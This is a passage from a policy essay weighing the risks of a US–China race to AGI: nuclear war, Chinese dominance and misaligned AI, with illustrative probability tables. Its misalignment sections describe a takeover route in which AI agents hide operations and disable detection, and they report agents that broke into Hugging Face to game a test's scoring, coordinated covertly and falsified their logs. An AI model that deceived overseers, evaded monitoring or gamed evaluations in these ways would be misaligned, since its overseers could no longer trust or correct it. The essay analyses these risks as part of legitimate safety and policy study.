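A nuclear war could matter even more if it led to a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The worst war in the *Nature Food* study would still leave well over a billion people alive, and famine would be mildest in countries such as Australia and Argentina, so cooling and hunger alone seem unlikely to cause extinction.

Surviving a nuclear war would not guarantee recovery. Countries that could still feed themselves might lose their supplies of fuel, fertiliser and medicine, and face large numbers of refugees. The National Academies warn that failures in trade, finance and communications could spread from one system to another. They do not estimate how likely this is or how long it would last, and their findings do not rule out permanent collapse.

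Unless Russia joined in, a nuclear exchange between the US and China would probably involve fewer weapons than one between the US and Russia, which would make collapse less likely. American land-based missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach China, so the American teams in the CSIS–MIT games generally avoided using them. In the Heritage exercise, Russia supplied China with missiles and launched cyberattacks on the United States.

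Any probability of permanent collapse is therefore speculative. If it were 1% after a strategic exchange, and 2% of wars led to such an exchange, then raising the chance of war by two percentage points would raise the chance of permanent collapse by about 4 in a million. That is negligible beside the other harms unless one gives great weight to future generations.

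## What race advocates fear from Chinese AGI leadership

Advocates of racing accept some added risk of war because they think Chinese leadership in AGI could be worse than most wars. Some fear losing markets and influence, others fear a Chinese military that nobody could resist, and a few fear a permanent world dictatorship. The dictatorship would be the worst of these outcomes, but it would also require the most things to go wrong first.

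### The case for racing

The fullest statement of these fears is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to follow AGI and to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. Applied to weapons, it might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

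Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a lead in superintelligence could do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

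He does not think nuclear weapons would save the loser. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. A dictator with these powers could impose his will abroad and would be very hard to overthrow at home. Soldiers and citizens have brought down dictatorships before, but an army of obedient robots would not mutiny, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty.

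Official arguments for racing are more modest. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its crash programme in 2024 out of concern for the balance of power. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can shift that balance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "race" in its title but deals mostly with regulation, data centres and exports. Its premise is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily.

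### Where Amodei differs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares much of this fear but no longer wants the United States to go as fast as it can. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", secure a lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, sees this as a peaceful route to reform, in which military strength would deter attacks, shared benefits would reward good behaviour, and AI would get information past the censors so that Chinese people could press for democracy themselves. In a later newspaper article with Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, Amodei urged the incoming Trump administration to take its chance to gain a historic advantage (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025).

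By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at global coordination.

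But Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, according to passages quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). A four-month lead would allow a delay of about four months. If the delay were longer, he fears that Chinese projects would pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

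Amodei therefore agrees with race advocates about slowing China, but he would use the American lead to make time for safety, whereas they would try to increase it. Advocates of speed were unimpressed; an article by Leavy (2026) was titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China's commerce ministry called the same plan further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November and quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

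Amodei also fears that Chinese companies would be careless about alignment, but that worry belongs with the risk of a misalignment catastrophe.

### Four levels of harm

The mildest harm is lost influence. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028, which The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In the good one, the United States tightens its chip controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the bad one, the controls have gaps, Chinese laboratories nearly catch up, and Huawei's data centres win customers around the world with cheaper models that are good enough. American companies would lose money and American officials would have less say over technical standards, but this alone would not take away other countries' freedom.

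Military coercion is more serious. A China with much better weapons might seize Taiwan, or show that it could and wait for the island's leaders to accept terms. It could also make demands of Japan or the Philippines that those countries would refuse today. If the United States fought back, the deaths would belong in the estimate for war, so this section should count only what China gained by threats or by winning.

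Race advocates also fear the spread of authoritarian rule. Anthropic argues that such rule has always depended on people willing to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may end this dependence. China could then control its own people more completely and sell the same tools to other governments. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

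The worst harm is a permanent worldwide dictatorship, in which China's rulers control every other country and nobody can ever remove them.

| Harm | Who has it in mind |
|---|---|
| Lost influence | AI Action Plan, Anthropic |
| Military coercion | The US–China Commission, Amodei, Aschenbrenner |
| Spread of authoritarian rule | Amodei, Anthropic |
| Permanent worldwide dictatorship | Aschenbrenner |

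These harms differ enormously in size. If all 6.8 billion people outside China would accept the risk of death used earlier for Taiwan (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) to avoid Chinese rule, the loss would be 68 million to 680 million life-equivalents, about 300 times Taiwan's. Many of them already live under dictators and would lose less, but these figures leave out people not yet born, who would matter a great deal if the dictatorship were permanent. The earlier table's estimate of 10 million life-equivalents for Chinese dominance would be far too low for the worst case and far too high for a loss of market share.

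None of these writers gives a probability for the outcome he fears. Aschenbrenner says some steps towards it seem "likely" or "plausible", and Amodei says a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but neither makes clear whether he thinks the chance is 5% or 50%.

### Five steps to a permanent dictatorship

Chinese AGI would lead to a permanent world dictatorship only if China reached AGI first by a large margin, perhaps a year or more, and that lead gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Its leaders would then have to use the advantage to dominate other countries, and their domination would have to last.

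The table gives three people's invented estimates for each step if the United States held back. Each estimate assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Middle view | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China reaches AGI first | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Its lead is large | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The lead gives a decisive advantage | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Beijing uses it to dominate others | 30% | 40% | 60% |
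| Chance of Chinese dominance | 0.4% | 3.2% | 18% |
| The dominance is permanent | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of permanent dictatorship | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |

Someone with the middle view thinks each step is about as likely as not, yet gives the worst outcome only about a 1 in 60 chance. The sceptic and the advocate differ by at most a factor of 3.5 on any one step, but their estimates of Chinese dominance differ by a factor of about 50. The 8% in the earlier table was therefore closer to the advocate's view than to the sceptic's.

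Racing would mainly affect the first two steps. Suppose that, in the middle view, racing reduced the chance of China reaching AGI first from 40% to 25%, and the chance that a Chinese lead would be large from 50% to 40%. The chance of Chinese dominance would then fall from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the chance of permanent dictatorship from 1.6% to 0.8%.

Multiplying separate estimates for each step can give the wrong answer, because the steps are not independent. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, AI improves itself explosively, and a large lead and a decisive advantage each have a 90% chance. In the other, progress is gradual and each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance on average, so multiplying gives 25%, but the chance that both happen is 41%. An advocate could fairly object that multiplying long chains of probabilities this way understates the danger.

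Other connections between the steps make the danger smaller. China has much less computing power than the United States, so if it did reach AGI first, its lead would probably be weeks rather than years. Self-improvement fast enough to make so short a lead decisive would also make the AI harder to control, and might end in catastrophe for China too.

### Getting ahead and staying ahead

Aschenbrenner argued that China could overcome the American advantage in chips by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He estimated in 2024 that Huawei's best AI chip offered only two to three times less performance for the money than a comparable Nvidia chip. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He thought American laboratories would probably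 have better algorithms, but that their security was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms.

The American advantage in computing power has survived so far. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, while the lead in research is only a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If that estimate is right, Chinese laboratories are making up much of the difference by copying, theft or cleverness.

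Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal them. Distillation or theft could let a country only a few months behind overtake the United States, but it also makes a large Chinese lead less likely. If China stole an American AGI, the United States would still have the original and nine times as many chips to run it on. China could pull far ahead only if it used the stolen system more recklessly, as Aschenbrenner fears it might, or if the United States lost its chip supply, for instance in a war over Taiwan. American companies could also copy Chinese models, at least until Beijing treated them as secrets.

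It is unclear what a lead would consist of. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and vehicles, or that an American company might be ahead in September and a Chinese one in October. Such a lead would matter militarily only if it let one side do something the other could not stop. But if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, a three-month lead means a wider gap in ability than it did two years ago.

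### Whether AGI gives a decisive advantage

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* uses a separate term, "DSA-AI", for AI that could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The distinction is useful because DSA-AI might be possible but much harder to build than AGI. Even with AGI, a country might need many years and many factories before it could disarm another.

The Gulf War is also weak evidence about an attack on a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon offers North Korea as a better example. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk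 of nuclear escalation. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and may win if it cares more about the outcome.

Fearon thinks even a perfect missile shield would not end this vulnerability. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, so a government could probably hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's country, or release them from underwater vehicles near that country's ports. He admits that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat all these measures, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

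Aschenbrenner could fairly object that the defender can't always adapt, because hiding weapons takes time and a sudden leap in AI would leave very little. But an attacker would have to find nearly all of the weapons at once, in an operation it could not rehearse, and a few surviving weapons could destroy several of its cities. A decisive advantage over the United States therefore seems possible but unlikely soon after AGI.

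Taiwan is much more exposed than the United States. It has no nuclear weapons, and China may accept a greater nuclear risk over the island than the United States would. Fearon himself says that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would help defenders more overall because attacking troops must expose themselves as they advance, which should be especially true of troops crossing a strait by ship. But an AI lead could still decide a war over Taiwan, even if it would not be decisive everywhere. Military coercion of Taiwan is a more realistic fear than the conquest of the United States. Racing could prevent that coercion or, as the earlier discussion of preventive war showed, provoke it.

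Fearon also expects new technology to spread slowly through armies and industries. An AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle many small disputes about how to use it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and offers a framework for explaining how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops.

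If factories matter more than models, the case for racing is weaker, but China is no less dangerous. Its manufacturing strength could make it militarily dominant in Asia even with the second-best AI, and reaching AGI first would not help the United States much. An American advantage in computing power might help more. Parrack argues that even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to assign several to defend against each Chinese attacker.

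### What Beijing would do with it

Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's rulers intend, but he infers the danger from their record of detaining a million Uyghurs, crushing Hong Kong's freedoms, threatening Taiwan and seeking a world order with China at its centre. An article in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a simplistic view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. A government can be brutal at home without wanting to rule the world. China's best-known territorial demands concern Taiwan, the South China Sea and its land borders, and it could satisfy all of them without dictating how distant countries such as Brazil are governed.

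A decisive advantage might change those aims. It would last only until another country built equally powerful AI, so even a cautious Chinese government would have a reason to stop others from doing so. That would mean supervising laboratories and data centres all over the world, which is itself a kind of domination. The same reasoning applies to the United States. Aschenbrenner wants it to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to see that as a modest aim.

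Whether Chinese domination would last depends partly on whether the AI kept obeying. Bauschard notices that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would reliably serve the Chinese state. An advocate can avoid the contradiction by treating these as two possible outcomes with separate probabilities, but they cannot both be likely. To outlast its founder, a dictatorship would also have to survive a struggle over who inherited control of the machines. Still, if AI did remove the need for human soldiers and police, it would remove the most common causes of a dictatorship's fall, so history would be a poor guide to how long one could last.

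An American victory would not necessarily free people in China. Beijing could automate its police without reaching AGI first or dominating anyone abroad. If it got AGI a year after the United States, it could build the same surveillance state a year later. Racing would prevent this only if the United States used its lead to keep China from ever having AGI or to change China's government. The entente that Amodei proposed in 2024 was meant to change that government by persuasion, but a Chinese leader might find it hard to distinguish the plan from an attempt to overthrow him.

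### Whether an American monopoly would be safer

If AGI would make China impossible to resist, it would do the same for the United States. Fearon remarks that racing for godlike powers would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. He cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on coups that AI could make possible. In their scenarios, a president, a general or the head of an AI company creates a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person, perhaps without anyone else noticing.

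Amodei also takes this danger seriously. He ranks AI companies, including his own, as the next source of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and could influence many millions of users. The Decoder reports that he demands democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic rivals, and that he worries about too few "fingers on the button". His critics doubt that this is enough. Current Affairs objects to giving such power to a military under Trump, and the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the whole strategy flawed and contrary to American security.

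The usual reply is that the United States has checks on power that China lacks. An American president faces elections, courts, state governments and a free press, as well as several companies that own the leading AI systems, while Xi faces no comparable opposition. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, and for that reason prefers a system in which people can experiment, compete and correct mistakes.

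AGI might weaken some of these checks. A court depends on officials to carry out its rulings, and a president who tried to stay in power after losing an election would need soldiers to obey him. If AI could replace soldiers and officials in Beijing, it could replace them in Washington too. A secret crash programme would increase this risk by giving a few people control of the best AI. American elections and courts also do little for foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States and might have little say over how an American monopoly on AGI was used.

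We can use the middle view to estimate how much safer an American monopoly would have to be. In that view, racing reduces the chance of a permanent Chinese dictatorship by 0.8 percentage points, but it also makes an American decisive advantage more likely. If the United States reaches AGI first whenever China does not, its chance of being first is 60% under restraint and 75% under racing. Suppose its lead has a 40% chance of being large under restraint and a 60% chance under racing, and that a large lead has a 40% chance of being decisive, the same as for China. Racing would then raise the chance of an American decisive advantage from about 10% to 18%.

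In the middle view, a Chinese decisive advantage has a one in five chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship, because Beijing has a 40% chance of using its advantage to dominate and, if it does, a 50% chance of keeping that dominance forever. Racing would make a permanent dictatorship more likely overall if an American decisive advantage had more than about a one in ten chance of ending in one. An American advantage would therefore have to be about half as likely as a Chinese one to end in dictatorship before racing reduced this danger. Democratic checks make that quite plausible, but much less so if the race led the government to suspend them.

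## How much racing adds to the risk of misaligned AGI

A dictatorship in either country would depend on an AGI that obeyed orders. If the AGI were misaligned, whoever built it would gain nothing, and people everywhere might lose control of their future. Racing could increase this risk by leaving less time for safety work, or reduce it by stopping a more careless rival from finishing first. Estimates of the risk range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two, so people could disagree widely about how much racing adds.

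### How misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe

Developers shape an AI's goals by rewarding behaviour they like during training, because they cannot write the goals in directly. As Rendall and colleagues point out, many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI that aims to benefit its users and one that aims only for high marks may be equally helpful in training, then act very differently when a dishonest answer would earn a higher mark. Tests may miss this difference because the leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

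A wrong goal is dangerous mainly because power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that aimed to maximise a company's sales could sell more if it controlled more computers, and would sell nothing if someone switched it off. It would have reason to acquire computers and keep itself running, even if it had no hostility to humans. A superintelligence might do this by copying itself to other machines or by persuading people to leave it on. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

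Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover the right values for itself. Rendall and colleagues answer that it might know what is right and still not do it. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger from misaligned AI is large or that it does not exist.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a route to catastrophe that does not need superintelligence at the start. AI agents working inside an AI company set up a hidden operation on its computers and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They recruit newer models as the company builds them. Because the company leaves more and more of its work to AI, the agents eventually control the development of its later systems. If governments and armies had come to depend on those systems, the agents could seize power by force.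 A company in a hurry would probably hand over work to AI sooner and spend less time looking for hidden operations.

### Forecasts of the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

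| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. American policy could hardly determine which of these happens, so racing would add much less risk through speed alone than the eight-point gap between them by 2100. For example, if racing raised the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 50%, it would add 0.8 points. This figure leaves out the risk from any carelessness that racing caused at a given speed. But it also includes AI catastrophes other than misalignment, such as terrorists using a model to design a disease, because the question does not separate them.

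Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about racing more directly. The experts gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after seeing each other's reasons. On average, they gave a 17% chance that an AI race would lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Their estimate dropped to 7% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken. The same precautions lowered their estimate for misalignment from about 17% to 9%.

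These numbers are much higher than the panel's partly because Saeri and colleagues called a harm catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. At $10 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths. The experts also had to imagine for themselves what the precautions would be, so the drop from 17% to 7% doesn't measure the effect of ending the race.

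*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several far more pessimistic estimates from researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's estimate depends on policy, but without a matching estimate for a world that does slow down, it can't be used to calculate how much risk racing adds.

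Language models' estimates vary less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself.

Older surveys found much the same disagreement. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey's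 framing skewed the answers.

Careful discussion does not guarantee agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

### A model of a careless race

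*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to explain why a team might take risks it would avoid if working alone. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

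A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the harder it is for a team to make up for poor skill by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing only its own caution. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

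> *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller

Two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 each choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team lowered its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because its AI has a 50% chance of being safe and a rival's success is worth nothing to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI would now be one percentage point less likely to be safe, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. At a caution of 0.8, the gain would be 0.008 and the loss still 0.005, so both teams would lower their caution until they reached 0.5.

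The formulas also give the chance of disaster for other values, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity make disaster more likely in all these cases. But extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries could reduce enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries, and reduce the number of teams by merging projects.

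In this model, teams are more likely to develop AGI carelessly when they can see each other's progress. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its own safety precautions to stay ahead. Kreps, by contrast, argued that seeing each other's progress would make war less likely.

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for the United States and China, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. Teams in the model also decide how cautious to be only once, and cannot stop to fix a problem they discover on the way. The model's most useful result is that sensible teams may take enormous risks even though each would prefer that they all be careful.

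### Why safety research needs a brake

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. They use a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer can handle AI safely up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, while ordinary AI research raises the capability of the developer's models. The developer tests how close the models are to the limit and, when they are about to cross it, has to stop or slow down until safety research catches up.

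Learning that a model is dangerous does little good if competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. Such competition would reduce the value of tests for dangerous abilities and audits that search for hidden goals. It would also reduce the value of methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI under control, since most researchers expect these to work only up to a certain level of capability.

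Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each model before a new one replaces it. Racing might attract enough money to hire twice as many researchers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to use most of their people and computers for capabilities work. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

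Companies in fierce competition sometimes hold back. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. The median expert on the panel saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But withholding a finished model is easier than pausing development, because the company can keep using the model and work on the next one. A pause long enough for a rival to overtake the company would be a better test of its willingness to hold back.

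### The case that racing lowers the risk

Aschenbrenner suggests that a country could use part of its lead for safety work. Whether racing to lengthen that lead helps depends on when extra time is most useful. Suppose racing brings AGI forward by a year but lengthens the American lead from three months to nine. American laboratories would lose 12 months of safety work on weaker models and gain up to six months with models close to AGI. If they used all six, they would benefit overall if a month of the later work were worth more than two months of the earlier work.

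The Armstrong model gives this argument some support. When all the racers know each other's skill, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 raises caution from 0.2 to 0.6. But the lead in this formula comes from greater skill. A country that got ahead by skipping safety work would have to make up that work before it was any safer than when it started.

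Racing may not lengthen the lead much either, if Chinese companies can copy American models or if Beijing speeds up in response. Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead without rushing American laboratories. The value of a lead is therefore a better argument for slowing China than for speeding up the United States.

Advocates of racing can also argue that alignment research needs better AI more than anything else. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need to study systems close to the dangerous kind. Strong models can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one, and Google DeepMind hopes AI will help people supervise AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its plan in 2024, reportedly without ever giving it the computing power it had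 promised.

This kind of help is already useful but not reliable. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, its team spent only six days at the company and had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

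A strong model might also do safety work badly on purpose. A misaligned model would have reason to deceive its designers and resist correction, and Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems already sometimes deceive people. A plan to race now and let AI solve alignment later depends on whether people can tell if the AI is really trying.

### If China builds it first

American restraint would not remove the risk of a misaligned Chinese AGI, and could increase it by making China more likely to finish first.

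In the middle view from the discussion of Chinese leadership, China has a 40% chance of reaching AGI first under restraint and 25% under racing. Suppose that an American AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe under restraint and 8% under racing, and that American policy does not affect how safe a Chinese AGI would be.

| Risk from a Chinese AGI | Total risk under restraint | Total risk under racing | Added by racing |
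|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 7.3% | +2.3 points |
| 10% | 7.0% | 8.5% | +1.5 points |
| 20% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 15.0% | 13.5% | −1.5 points |

If only American AGI is counted, racing adds three points to the risk of catastrophe, from 3% to 6%, whatever the risk from China. When Chinese AGI is counted too, racing makes a catastrophe less likely if a Chinese AGI would be more than four times as dangerous as a cautious American one. That is possible, but advocates of racing would need to show it. An American race might also make Chinese laboratories less careful. If it raised the risk from a Chinese AGI from 10% to 16%, racing would again add three points to the risk of catastrophe. The country that finished second would probably build an AGI too, and that could also go wrong.

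Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one team holds back alone, but we can do so from their rules. We can call the two teams with full enmity in the earlier case the United States and China, and assume that the United States always chooses full caution.

| | Disaster | Safe American AGI | Safe Chinese AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| US fully cautious, China adjusts | 12% | 33% | 54% |
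| US fully cautious, China does not adjust | 44% | 13% | 44% |

Almost all the benefit of the United States holding back alone depends on whether China notices and responds. If China knows that the United States will not cut corners, it has less need to gamble and raises its own caution from 0.5 to about 0.8. Disaster becomes much less likely, and the United States has a better chance of building a safe AGI. If China does not respond, American caution does little except help China win.

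### What the incidents of 2026 show about racing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also falsified parts of their own activity records, though METR saw this only on a small scale.

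Cotra, one of the investigators, felt that the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expected that within six months the leading agents would be able to set up the kind of hidden operation she fears. Her estimate is a personal judgement, and the agents were trying to get a passing mark and made little effort to hide from humans. But they built their message board inside software that OpenAI ran for its agents, and their methods for falsifying records could have misled human reviewers too, which is uncomfortably close to the first step she describes.

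The break-in shows that the danger is real, but it is weak evidence that racing against China causes it. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, and would have reason to hurry even if the US government were unconcerned about Chinese AI. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Competition could explain these incidents, but so could a technical problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, even without time pressure. Perhaps the best sign of haste is that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart but let them all download software from one store, which METR understands was not designed to isolate its users.

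OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident despite competition. It gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Competition can also reward some kinds of safety, because customers do not want agents that break rules. But the least careful developer may still reach AGI first, and a government that cares mainly about speed has little reason to hold that developer back.

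### How large the added probability could be

Forecasters do not seem to have compared the risk of misaligned AGI under racing with the risk under restraint, so any estimate of the difference is a judgement. For someone who puts the risk under restraint between 5% and 10%, it seems reasonable to assume that racing adds one or two percentage points. Racing could lower the risk by a point or two if Chinese laboratories would be much more careless than American ones, or raise it by three or more points if American racing made both sides careless.

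In the example with a 10% risk from a Chinese AGI, racing raised the total risk from 7% to 8.5%, or by about a fifth. Applying the same proportion to other estimates of the total risk gives very different increases in percentage points.

| Risk under restraint | Added by racing |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 1 point |
| 20% | 4 points |
| 50% | 10 points |

The sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could therefore agree on how racing affects safety and still differ by a factor of more than 150 on how much risk it adds.

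## Whether China would race if the United States held back

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take a lead it had thought out of reach. Its response would affect the risks of war, misalignment and Chinese dominance, so comparing American racing with restraint requires an estimate of how likely China is to race in each case.

The invented numbers below give the chance of each harm depending on who races.

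| Who races | War | Misalignment catastrophe | Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Only China | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Only the United States | 8% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Both | 9% | 9% | 3% |

The effect of American racing is the difference between two of these rows, and which two depends on what China does. The next table gives that effect in percentage points.

| China's behaviour | War | Misalignment catastrophe | Chinese dominance |
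|---|---|---|---|
| Races whatever the US does | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Races only if the US races | +3 | +5 | +2 |
| Never races | +2 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Races only if the US holds back | +1 | −1 | −5.5 |

If China races regardless, American restraint lowers the risks of war and misalignment by two points each and raises the risk of Chinese dominance by three. If China races only when the United States does, restraint lowers the risk of war by three points and the risk of misalignment by five. It also makes Chinese dominance less likely, so there is no trade-off. The last row shows the case most favorable to racing, in which the American lead discourages China from competing and a slowdown would tempt it to try.

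### The prisoner's dilemma

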